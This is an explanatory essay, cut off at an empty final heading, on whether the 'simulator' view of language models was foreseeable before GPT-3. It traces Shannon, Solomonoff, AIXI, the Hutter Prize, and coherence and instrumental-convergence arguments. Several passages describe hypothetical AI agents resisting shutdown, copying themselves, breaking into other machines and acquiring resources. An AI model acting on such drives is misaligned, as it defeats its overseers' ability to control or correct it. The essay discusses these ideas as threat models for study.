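# Could the simulator view of language models have been predicted before GPT-3?

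## What the simulator view says, and what would count as predicting it

The simulator view holds that a language model is best seen as a system that can simulate many characters, each with its own goals, rather than as one agent with a goal. A language model is a program trained to give probabilities for the next piece of a text, and it underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A writer using the name Janus argued for the view in September 2022, in an online essay called "Simulators". Janus came to it after long use of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in May 2020. Most earlier writing on the risks of advanced AI had started from the picture of a single machine pursuing a single aim. Whether anyone could have reached the simulator view before GPT-3 depends on what exactly the view contains and how much of it an earlier text must contain to count as a prediction.

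### Next-token prediction

Language models handle text as a string of tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given the first n. The text so far is called the context, and the text a user supplies to start the model off is called the prompt.

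Training uses text that people have already written. The sentence "The ship left port" gives the model several tokens to predict, such as the one after "The" and the one after "The ship". For each prediction, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the penalty on the same text would be slightly smaller. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, which means training a system to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest.

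Because the loss is logarithmic, a model minimizes it by outputting the true frequency of each continuation. If a phrase continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, a model that outputs 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that puts 99% on the more common continuation has an average loss of 1.39. This holds whether the continuations are facts, mistakes, lies or jokes, so training pushes the model towards what people would write, which is often different from what is true.

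To generate text from a trained model, one draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. Repeating this produces text of any length. A program that only predicts the next token can therefore write a letter, a play or an interview, and a second run from the same prompt will usually give a different text.

GPT-3 did this on a scale that nobody had tried before. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that it had 175 billion parameters, could take in 2,048 tokens of context, and trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with about a fifth from books and Wikipedia. The main finding was that the context alone could set the model a task. The researchers put a few worked examples before a new case and let the model continue the pattern, without changing its parameters. In one test,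 the model had to give the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76% right when it had only the passage. Putting fill-in-the-blank examples in front raised this to 86%, since they showed that exactly one word should follow.

A model with only this training is called a base model. Companies usually train it further to act as an assistant, in part by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. The simulator view is primarily about base models.

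### Simulator and simulacra

Writers on AI risk had already named the kinds of machine they expected. A goal-directed agent chooses actions by how it expects them to affect some goal. An oracle AI only answers questions and is meant to answer them truthfully. Janus held that a base model fits neither description. When prompted with a question, it may continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would. If the prompt is the opening of a conversation between two people who believe the earth is flat, a good prediction of the next line will be false. The model also doesn't stick to one aim, since it writes a speech for a policy from one prompt and a speech against it from the next.

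Janus proposed two words for what was left over. The simulator is the model, which is trained to predict text and can be run forward to generate it. A simulacrum (plural simulacra) is a character or process that appears in the generated text. The simulator is meant to relate to its simulacra as the laws of physics relate to the things that obey them. The same laws govern a fox and the rabbit it is chasing, but we don't attribute the goals of either animal to physics. Likewise, when a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, even though the student's pen obeyed physical law. Janus thought that people who said "GPT-3 believes this" or "GPT-3 cannot do that" were mistakenly attributing to the simulator what they had observed in one simulacrum, produced by one prompt. The jump from 76% to 86% on the last-word test is a mild example, because the measured ability changed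 while the model stayed the same.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a model isn't committed to a single character. A human player picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot has only the text so far, so it generates each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, and when the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that, in the same way, the text so far is compatible with a whole range of characters at any moment, and each new line narrows the range.

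On a modest reading, the simulator view treats the text as the state of the simulation and the model as the rule that takes the text from one state to the next. This leaves open how the model computes its probabilities. Critics have attacked the essay on a stronger reading than the view needs, in which the model contains a working miniature of the world and runs it forward to predict what people will write.

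### Five claims

The view is a bundle, and earlier writers might have held some parts of it without the rest. It comes apart into five claims:

1. Predicting human text well requires modelling the people and situations behind it.
2. A system trained only to predict does not thereby try to influence the world.
3. Run forward, such a system produces characters whose goals vary with the prompt and may conflict.
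4. Ordinary machine learning would produce such a system before anyone built a goal-directed superintelligence, an AI that pursues its own aims with far more than human ability.
5. People would get useful or dangerous work from the system through these characters.

The reasoning behind the first claim is that easy gains run out. A program that only counts which words tend to follow which will do well on stock phrases but badly on a landlord's letter that begins "I have now asked you three times to", because the next words depend on what the tenant has done and how angry the landlord is. As the penalty falls, more and more of the remaining improvement has to come from cases like this. The claim is about what very good prediction requires, and it leaves open whether anyone can build a program that predicts so well.

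The word "thereby" is important in the second claim. An agent that valued accurate prediction would have reasons to make the world more predictable, to acquire more computing power and to prevent people from switching it off. Janus argued that a base model has no such reasons because its training text is fixed beforehand. The model's output at one point never changes what it has to predict next, so training never rewards an output for its consequences. This argument is about what training encourages. A system could still pick up aims by accident, and Janus made the whole thesis conditional on that not happening. The argument also doesn't cover further training by reinforcement learning, which does reward actions for their results.

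Janus called the third claim the prediction orthogonality thesis and stated it in a strong form, that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own ability. The reasoning is that people with incompatible goals wrote the training text, and a predictor has to be able to predict all of them, including the foolish ones. A better predictor can therefore still produce incompetent characters.

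The fourth claim is about the order in which people would invent things, rather than what a predictor would be like. Janus admitted to having once assumed the opposite order, in which simulated people would arrive only after superintelligence unless somebody first copied a human brain into a computer. The last claim is partly about users. Shanahan and colleagues point out that once a dialogue system can send e-mail, the difference between acting and playing the part of someone who acts "starts to look a little moot".

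Someone without a computer could reach the first three claims by thinking about what perfect prediction of human writing would involve. The claim about the order of inventions can't be reached that way, and it was probably the hardest to get right, because it requires a bet on one line of engineering over others that looked at least as good. The claims are also fairly independent. Someone could accept the first claim, that a good predictor must model people, but doubt the second, fearing the predictor more because it models people. It is also possible to work out in detail what a perfect predictor's characters would be like while regarding the machine as purely theoretical.

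### Three grades of anticipation

A text gets the lowest grade of anticipation if it explicitly states one of the claims. A claim that a reader has to piece together using knowledge of GPT-3 doesn't count. A text gets the middle grade if it connects several claims, for instance by arguing that because a predictor of human writing must model many people, its output will have no single goal. It gets the highest grade if it forecasts that people are likely to build such a predictor by ordinary machine learning, and that the predictor will matter. A conditional ("if we had a perfect predictor, then…") belongs in the middle grade even if its second half turns out to be accurate. A forecast doesn't have to use the word "simulator", name the internet as the source of text, or identify the right kind of neural network.

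What "could" have been predicted depends on the grade. If one person forecast the system, then forecasting it was possible. If the claims were all in print but in separate places, that shows much less, since putting them together may have been the difficult part.

The cut-off is 28 May 2020, the date of the GPT-3 paper. This is generous, because GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, had been public since February 2019, and Brown and colleagues describe their method as a fairly straightforward scaling up of it. Someone writing in late 2019 deserves less credit for describing such a model than someone writing in 2009, because they could already examine a small working example.

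### Why only texts of the time count

People who know how something turned out are poor judges of how foreseeable it was. The classic evidence comes from Fischhoff's experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four were given a false report. English-speaking students who had no report gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, over several events and groups of students. In every one, students who were told that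 an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than those who had no report, and the average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

Two further results bear on a search for forerunners. The students rated how relevant each fact in the description was, and their ratings shifted with the reported ending. Students who believed that the British had won thought it important that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the British had lost thought it rather unimportant. Trying to ignore the ending hardly helped. When Fischhoff told new students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who had not known it, the reported outcome gained 8.7.

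Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated the "ignore the ending" experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. The size of the effect in this set-up is therefore uncertain. But Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies also found the bias in many settings outside the laboratory, including patent evaluation, where the task is to judge whether an invention was obvious before somebody made it. According to the same review, warning people about the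 bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might.

Asking people what they predicted doesn't solve the problem, because they misremember. In early 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked weeks or months after the trips to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. So a statement from 2023 that its author had expected language models since 2012 is very weak evidence unless there is a text from 2012. Later histories can mislead too. *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2017) compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a range of events. Most showed no hindsight bias, but articles on disasters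 did, and biased articles made their readers more biased, even readers who already knew of the event.

Using only texts from the time avoids errors from faulty memory and later retelling, but the choice of texts is still biased. Anyone who starts from GPT-3 and works backwards will notice the passages that resemble it, just as Fischhoff's students noticed the officers' caution. Reading what else the same author expected partly corrects for this. A paragraph about a predictor that can imitate many speakers is weaker evidence of foresight if the rest of the book is about planning for a machine with one goal.

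## Text prediction as a path to intelligence, 1948 to 2007

People used text prediction to generate text before they had computers to do it. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories engineer who founded information theory, generated imitation English by hand from a book. He copied a word, turned to another page, read until the same word came up, and copied the word after it. Repeating this produces text in which each word follows the one before it about as often as it does in print. One sample began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Neighbouring words fit together, but the sentence as a whole makes no sense, because each word was chosen using only the one before it.

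### How predictable English is

Shannon wanted to know how far one could shorten English text without losing any of it, which depends on how well the next letter can be predicted. Prediction is measured with the same logarithmic penalty used to train language models, but in base 2, so the unit is the bit. The penalty is 1 bit for a letter to which the predictor gave a probability of 50%, and 2 bits for one with 25%.

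Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, used a person as the predictor because nobody could yet build a good one. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, counting the space as a letter, and heard the right answer after each mistake. In one passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. In another test, the subject kept guessing each letter until they got it right. Of 102 letters, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five.

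These guess numbers are enough to recover the original text. An identical twin of the subject, who would make exactly the same guesses, could turn the list 1, 1, 1, 5 back into the passage by guessing at each letter as many times as the list says. The text therefore can't require more bits per letter than the list does, and the list is highly compressible because most of it is ones. This gave Shannon an upper bound on the bits per letter, and a further argument about ideal guessing gave a lower one.

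To measure how much context helps, Shannon had a subject guess the next letter in passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With no preceding letters, the best guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. With 100 preceding letters, the subject's first guess was right 80 times in 100, and Shannon put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The entropy would be 4.76 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely, and tables of three-letter combinations only reduce the estimate to about 3.1. The bounds are rough because they come from small samples, but most of the gap between 3.1 and 1.3 must come from what a reader knows beyond spelling.

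Shannon described this as knowledge of the statistics of the language, such as its idioms, clichés and grammar. The paper doesn't discuss who wrote the passage or what that person wanted. It comes closest in remarking that errors occurred mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, "where the line of thought has more possibility of branching out".

### Two writers and one predictor

Knowing who is writing also reduces the number of bits a predictor needs. Suppose a pile of unsigned letters is half by one writer and half by another, and both address the reader as either "sir" or "friend". The first writer uses "sir" 80% of the time and the second 20%. Over the whole pile, "sir" makes up half the cases, so a predictor that ignores the writer gives each word a probability of 50% and needs 1 bit every time. A predictor that knew the writer would need 0.32 bits for that writer's usual word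 and 2.32 bits for the unusual one, an average of 0.72 bits.

The letters are unsigned, but the words themselves are evidence. Suppose a letter has said "sir" twice. The first writer does this with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Since the two were equally likely at the start, the first writer now has weight 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94. The best probability for another "sir" is the weighted average of the two habits:

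0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76

A predictor that infers the writer in this way does almost as well as one that knows the writer. Its probability for a whole letter is the average of the probabilities under the two writers, so it is at least half the probability under the true one. Halving a probability adds one bit, so the predictor needs at most one extra bit for the entire letter, however long it is. With 100 places to fill, the predictor that ignores the writer needs 100 bits on average, the one that knows the writer needs about 72, and the one that infers the writer needs at most about 73. A training process that penalizes bits therefore rewards inferring the writer, even though nobody has labelled the letters by writer.

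Now let the predictor continue the letter, in the way a language model generates text. The chance that the next two words are both "sir" is 0.765 for the first. That word raises the first writer's weight to 0.985 and the chance of another "sir" to 0.791, and the product is 0.605. Alternatively, pick one writer at random with weights 0.94 and 0.06 and let that writer finish the letter. The chance of two more "sirs" is then 0.94 × 0.64 + 0.06 × 0.04, which is again 0.605 before rounding the weights. The two procedures agree for every possible continuation, of any length:

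P(continuation | text so far) = Σ (weight of writer i) × P(continuation | writer i, text so far)

So sampling from the predictor is equivalent to picking a writer at random, in proportion to the weights, and letting that writer continue, even though the program never makes that choice. If the next word is "friend", the first writer's weight drops from 0.94 to 0.80, and the predictions for the rest of the letter change accordingly.

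The predictor's letters also differ from an average writer's, because nearly every one has the habits of one writer or the other. If the predictor starts from a blank page and fills ten places, it produces exactly five "sirs" in under 3% of letters. An average writer, who used each word half the time, would do so in about 25%. If the two writers were arguing for and against a new bridge, most of the predictor's letters would likewise take a side, and the opening lines would largely determine which.

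In this small example, the third of the five claims, that a predictor run forward produces characters whose goals vary with the prompt, follows from Bayes' rule, which dates from the eighteenth century. But the example assumes that the predictor already has an exact description of both writers. Learning such descriptions from unsigned letters is the hard part, and a model of a person requires much more than a frequency for "sir".

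### A predictor for every computable source

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff extended this kind of averaging from a list of known sources to all sources that a computer program could describe. Imagine feeding a general-purpose computer a program made of coin tosses. The universal prior of a sequence x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

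The sum leaves out any program that is just a shorter one with unused bits added to the end. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024 and a particular 20-bit program with probability of about one in a million, so simple explanations get most of the weight. The probability that a given symbol comes next is M of the sequence with that symbol added, divided by M of the sequence so far. Programs take the place of the two writers. Each new observation eliminates the programs that would have output something else, and the remaining programs share the weight.

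The one-bit bound carries over too. If the true source has a description k bits long, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor over the whole sequence is at most about k bits higher than that of a predictor given the source from the start. For human writing, k would be enormous but fixed, while the amount of text can grow without limit. No computer can calculate M, however, because there is no general way to find out whether a program that has output nothing for a long time will ever output anything.

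The ideal predictor has no goals. It takes a sequence and returns probabilities, and there is nothing in its definition about which continuation would be better. (Writers in the 2010s pointed out that some of the programs in the sum might themselves contain agents.)

### AIXI adds the goal

Marcus Hutter, then at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Switzerland, built an ideal agent around this predictor in 2000 and called it AIXI. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives xₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. It has to choose its action at step k so as to collect as much reward as possible up to some final step m. Hutter's rule is:

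```
aₖ = arg max   Σ   …   max   Σ   (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)
         aₖ    xₖ      aₘ    xₘ
```

The last factor is the predictor:

ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−length of q), over all programs q that output x₁…xₘ when given a₁…aₘ

This is Solomonoff's sum, except that each program now stands for an environment that responds to the agent's actions. The terms to the left of ξ are for choosing an action. The bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do next, and each "max" represents the agent picking its best action at a later step. The outermost "arg max" returns the action with the highest expected total reward.

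The predictor can be separated from the part that chooses actions. Putting a minus sign in front of the bracket would make the agent try to collect as little reward as possible, without changing the predictor. Removing the actions, rewards and maximization leaves only Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter was explicit about this division, and the title of a 2001 paper includes a phrase for each part, "Algorithmic Probability and Sequential Decisions".

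So a general predictor without goals had a precise definition 56 years before GPT-3, and by 2000 a formula showed exactly what to add to turn it into an agent. The mathematics falls short of the second claim, that training a system only to predict does not make it try to influence the world, and at most implies it. Solomonoff's and Hutter's formulas describe ideals, not systems produced by training. The sequence predictor does not influence the world because its definition gives it no way to act, but that does not settle whether a machine trained to approximate it would try to.

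### Text compression as a test for AI

Any predictor can be used to compress files. The sender and the receiver both run it, as Shannon's twins did, and likely text gets a short code. Suppose a predictor gives "t" a probability of 0.1, then "h" 0.2, then "e" 0.3. The word "the" then has probability 0.006 and takes 7.4 bits, compared with the usual 24 for three characters. Better predictors produce smaller files, so the size of a compressed file measures how good the predictor is.

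Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, proposed this measure as a test for AI in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999). The usual test was Alan Turing's, in which a judge holds a typed conversation with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney argued that answering "What are roses?" takes the same knowledge of the world as filling the blank in "Roses are ___". He also argued that perfect compression is harder than passing Turing's test. A machine can fool the judge by always giving the most likely answer, but a perfect compressor has to match how often people would give each possible answer.

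Mahoney tried seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and a Thomas Hardy novel. The best needed 1.86 and 1.94 bits per letter respectively, well above Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 for human prediction. Mahoney then scrambled the texts by swapping phrases, whole words, or letters within words. The swaps were reversible, so they left the amount of information unchanged, but they hurt the better compressors more. Better prediction therefore went along with more use of grammar and meaning.

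The following year Mahoney wrote a compressor built on a neural network. It estimated the next character from up to five preceding ones, and after each prediction it adjusted its weights to reduce the error, which is in outline how GPT-3 learned. Mahoney (2000), in *Neural Network Compression FAQ*, had a section on how text compression would solve AI. Suppose a machine had the true probability P of every string of text. Asked a question q, it could give each answer a with probability

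P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

and its answers would have the same distribution as a person's. The actual program managed 2.0 to 2.2 bits per character, and Mahoney thought that solving AI would take about 1.

Mahoney (2006) set out the argument more fully in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. Here q can be a whole dialogue that ends in a question, so the machine can hold a conversation. Mahoney also answered the objection that much human knowledge doesn't come from reading, arguing that a blind person can tell you the colour of the sky, and that skills people can't learn from words, such as swimming, can't be tested in words either. Mahoney considered it an open question whether a program could really learn all this from unlabelled text.

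### The Hutter Prize

The argument soon led to a cash prize. Bowery (2006), in *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*, announced a fund of 50,000 euros from Hutter on 6 August. Contestants had to compress a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia so that a program could restore it exactly. An entry that was smaller than the previous record by some percentage won that percentage of the fund, with a minimum of 1%, or 500 euros. An entry's size included the decompression program, because otherwise a contestant could hide the whole text inside it.

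The record to beat was 18,324,887 bytes, set by one of Mahoney's own programs. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Alexander Rhatushnyak cut this by 6.8% in September 2006 and received 3,416 euros. He won again in May 2007 with a result equivalent to 1.319 bits per character. A post by Baldrson on the technology site Slashdot, *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, described this as almost human performance because Shannon's upper bound was 1.3. The comparison was poor because Shannon's figure was for plain prose in 27 symbols, while the Wikipedia file was full of formatting code that compresses easily. Mahoney had already pointed out that nobody had measured how well people could predict this file. Rhatushnyak's winning entry of 2017 went below 1.3, reaching 1.225 bits per character, but it was still only a file compressor.

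Critics on Usenet doubted the idea. David Kinny, replying to Bowery's announcement, called Mahoney's ideal predictor a gigantic lookup table in disguise. He expected purely statistical programs to win because any treatment of meaning would only make the program bigger. Mahoney answered that the size limit ruled out a lookup table. Most sentences have never occurred before, so a small program has to find rules that cover them. Kinny was right about the programs of the time, which got their gains mainly from patterns of characters and words. Mahoney's answer concerned the limit of compression, where programs would have nothing more to gain from those patterns. The prize's current *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page, written after GPT-3, illustrates the point with 12 words missing from an article on web documents. Copying nearby words fills some of the gaps, but one requires counting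 the types in a list and another requires knowing the names of markup languages.

Counting the program toward an entry's size kept the contest fair, but it also discouraged the large models that eventually worked. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so an entry that included them would have been thousands of times larger than the original file. Mahoney also argued against using much more than a gigabyte of text, because he thought a program with more could do well enough by counting phrases. The recent essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* concludes that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years.

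### What was missing in 2007

In 2022, Janus reported knowing of no explicit discussion before GPT of what text prediction would amount to if it kept improving, apart from a consensus among Wikipedia editors that understanding language is as hard as AI in general. That may well be true of what Janus had read, but Mahoney had discussed this limiting case about two decades earlier, in 1999 and 2000. Mahoney concluded that the predictor would pass the Turing test, which was one of the consequences Janus listed. By 2006, Mahoney had also described how to hold a conversation by extending a transcript.

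Janus added the idea of many simulated characters. Mahoney stated about half of the first claim, that good prediction requires knowledge of the situations people write about, but said little about modelling the people. Mahoney also came very close to the third claim without making it. If someone asks the ideal machine for its name, it answers according to P(qa)/P(q), giving each name as often as people would. The name then becomes part of the text, and later answers have to fit it. A different run would produce a different person. All of this follows from the formula, as the two writers' letters do, but Mahoney treated the differences between people as a margin of error. The judge would expect humans to vary, so the machine would not have to match any one of them exactly.

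The fourth claim, about which kind of AI would come first, is absent. Bowery hoped that the prize would speed up progress towards AI, but he did not forecast that this line of research would get there first. Mahoney said it was not known whether the benchmark would lead to AI. The fifth claim is also absent. Mahoney listed speech recognition and translation as uses for a good language model, and neither involves having a simulated character do work.

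Mahoney therefore gets the lowest grade of anticipation for part of the first claim, and just misses the middle grade. One reason may be that text prediction was closely associated with theories of goal-seeking agents. When Mahoney gave three arguments on Usenet for why text compression implies AI, the first was Hutter's proof about the best behaviour for such an agent. On his contest page, Hutter still defines intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and values prediction because an agent needs it to act well.

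## Why writing on AI risk assumed a single goal-directed agent, 2000 to 2019

Hutter's formula for AIXI separated the predictor from the part that chooses actions, but most people who wrote about the risks of advanced AI over the next two decades considered the two together. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is a poor fit for a system that predicts very well but never plans. Bostrom wanted to know what a machine with all of these skills would do with them. That depends on what the machine is trying to achieve, so this literature is largely about goals.

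### Goals that somebody would have to write

The earliest work treated goals as an engineering problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the following year he described the design features that would make an AI benevolent in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0: The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures*. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, likewise expected the designers of a superintelligence to specify its original motivations. In both works, people give the machine its goal, and the danger is that they will give it the wrong one.

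Knowing a system's goal is also useful for prediction. In a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He could predict that they would arrive at the airport without being able to predict a single turn. Yudkowsky used the term "optimization process" for anything that steers the world towards a small target in this way, including natural selection, which has no mind. The idea would appeal to someone thinking about superintelligence, because people who knew the target of a machine much cleverer than themselves could predict roughly where things would end up, even though they couldn't foresee its individual moves.

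In the same chapter, Yudkowsky repeatedly warned against assuming too much. He thought that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia, and told readers to resist generalizing about all possible minds. He compared early faith in neural networks to alchemy. He also described a path to catastrophe in which researchers assemble an AI from working algorithms without understanding how the whole system works. That is a fair description of how people built GPT-3, but Yudkowsky presented it as a mistake to avoid rather than a kind of machine to study.

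### The money pump

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would acquire well-defined goals more or less whatever their designers did. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that certain drives would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. His argument starts from the disadvantages of having inconsistent preferences.

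Yudkowsky later explained this cost with a pizza example in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Suppose a customer prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and the waiter is about to serve mushroom.

1. The customer pays one cent to get pineapple instead of mushroom.
2. The waiter offers onion in place of the pineapple at no charge, and the customer accepts.
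3. The waiter offers mushroom in place of the onion at no charge, and the customer accepts again.

The customer now has the original slice and one cent less. If the waiter charges a cent for every swap, each round of three swaps costs three cents, and a hundred rounds cost three dollars. A customer who ranked onion above pineapple and pineapple above mushroom would pay at most two cents to reach onion, then refuse further swaps. Numerical scores for the three toppings can match the second customer's choices but not the first's, because onion would need a higher score than itself.

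These scores are utilities. They can also deal with chance, if one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected utility. Say that an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take an apple and toss a coin, paying an orange for heads and three plums for tails. The expected utility of accepting is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (3 × 0.5) = 1.75

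which is more than the 1 for keeping the apple. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a general result about such choices. Imagine somebody who can compare any two gambles, whose preferences don't go in circles, who doesn't treat tiny changes in probability as all-important, and who ignores whatever two gambles have in common. This person's choices will always match those of someone maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Yudkowsky and others call this and similar results coherence theorems, because they show what it takes for a set of choices to hang together.

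To turn this into a forecast about machines, Omohundro needed a reason why an AI's preferences would be coherent, since those of people and animals often aren't. In his view, markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that some rival is currently exploiting, but a machine that can examine and rewrite its own program would look for every possible weakness and remove all those that were easy enough to fix. In the limit, this produces a rational economic agent with an explicit utility function. Yudkowsky's claim was slightly weaker. He thought strong optimization would remove any incoherence simple enough for people to spot, so an advanced AI would look coherent to us even if it wasn't perfectly so.

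Omohundro's argument covers fewer machines than the phrase "of any design" suggests. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), a transcript of a talk from March 2008, begins by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world. The system could be built from neural networks or theorem provers, but it had to have a goal. Mahoney's text compressor, which had already been public for eight years, falls outside this definition and therefore outside the argument, however good such a program might become.

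### From almost any goal to survival and resources

Coherence alone doesn't make a machine dangerous. Bostrom's 2012 paper added two theses to the argument. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal.

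A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might calculate a billion a day. Delaying its shutdown from tomorrow until a year from now would raise its remaining output from one billion digits to 365 billion, and a second computer would double that. The machine therefore has a reason to stay running and acquire computers, even though its goal mentions neither. Bostrom listed five such intermediate goals: surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Limiting the final goal may not remove the reason to acquire resources. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources after making them, in order to recheck the count, if nothing else served its goal better.

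Omohundro's example was a chess robot. He expected that unless people designed it very carefully, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself. Chess programs have since become far better than any human without doing this, probably because they search only through moves on the board, which don't include preventing a shutdown. The argument applies only to a system that can foresee how its actions affect the wider world, including itself. Bostrom was more explicit about such conditions. He said that the final goal has to extend into the future, and that the case for unlimited expansion is clearest for an agent with no serious rivals. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both theses to a much wider public.

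This reasoning also applies to agents that aren't whole computer programs. A character in a story who wants more digits of pi has a reason to stay alive. On the simulator view, instrumental convergence would therefore apply to simulacra and not to the simulator. Bostrom's paper doesn't consider such a case, since each of its agents is a system with its own final goal.

### What the theorems leave open

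Yudkowsky's essay on coherence describes Robert, a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants to save as many lives as possible. If Robert succeeds, his decisions will fit some price per life. For example, he might have accepted every option that saved a life for less than $500,000 and rejected every more expensive one. The theorem doesn't show that Robert has a price in mind, a point Yudkowsky is careful about but summaries of the argument often omit. Robert may find the idea repugnant and just move money around until he can't see how to save anyone else.

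A coherent agent can be described as maximizing expected utility. The prediction that training will produce a machine with a single goal needs three more premises: that the machine will have preferences at all, that those preferences will be about how the world turns out, and that something will remove the inconsistencies among them. No coherence theorem establishes any of these.

Bostrom had already questioned the last premise in 2012. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and removing them may not be worth the effort. Bostrom concluded that money pumps give no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency. His theses didn't depend on such a reason, since they were about agents that already had goals.

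In December 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, criticized the other two in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He argued that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because one can construct the function afterwards by giving a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of events that the behaviour produced and 0 to every other sequence. By this standard, the pizza customer who makes three swaps and loses a cent is a perfect maximizer, and so is a program that types letters at random. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, such arguments can't rule out behaviour without a goal, because they don't rule out any behaviour.

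A base model passes the test in the same trivial way. Whatever tokens it generates maximize some utility function, but we can't use that function to predict what the model will do with the next prompt. So nobody could have used the theorems to show that a powerful text predictor must have a goal.

Defenders of the coherence argument mostly accepted the logic of the objections to it but disputed their importance. Brangus, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. A commenter on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* agreed that the theorems don't rule out tool AI, which computes and displays options without acting on them, but considered it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour can be rationalized as maximizing expected utility.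 Grace (2021), writing after GPT-3, argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an agent that keeps losing by its own standards has a reason to become more coherent, and that its designers and competitors add to the pressure.

This is a good reply for systems whose training scores them on results. If a program gets points for delivering parcels, it loses points by driving in circles, and training will tend to eliminate the circling. But the coherence then comes from the scoring, and a different kind of scoring can produce something else. Next-token prediction rewards a language model for matching the writer's level of coherence, so when the writer of a training text is arguing in circles, the model gets a lower penalty by predicting that the next sentence will continue the circular argument.

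### States and histories

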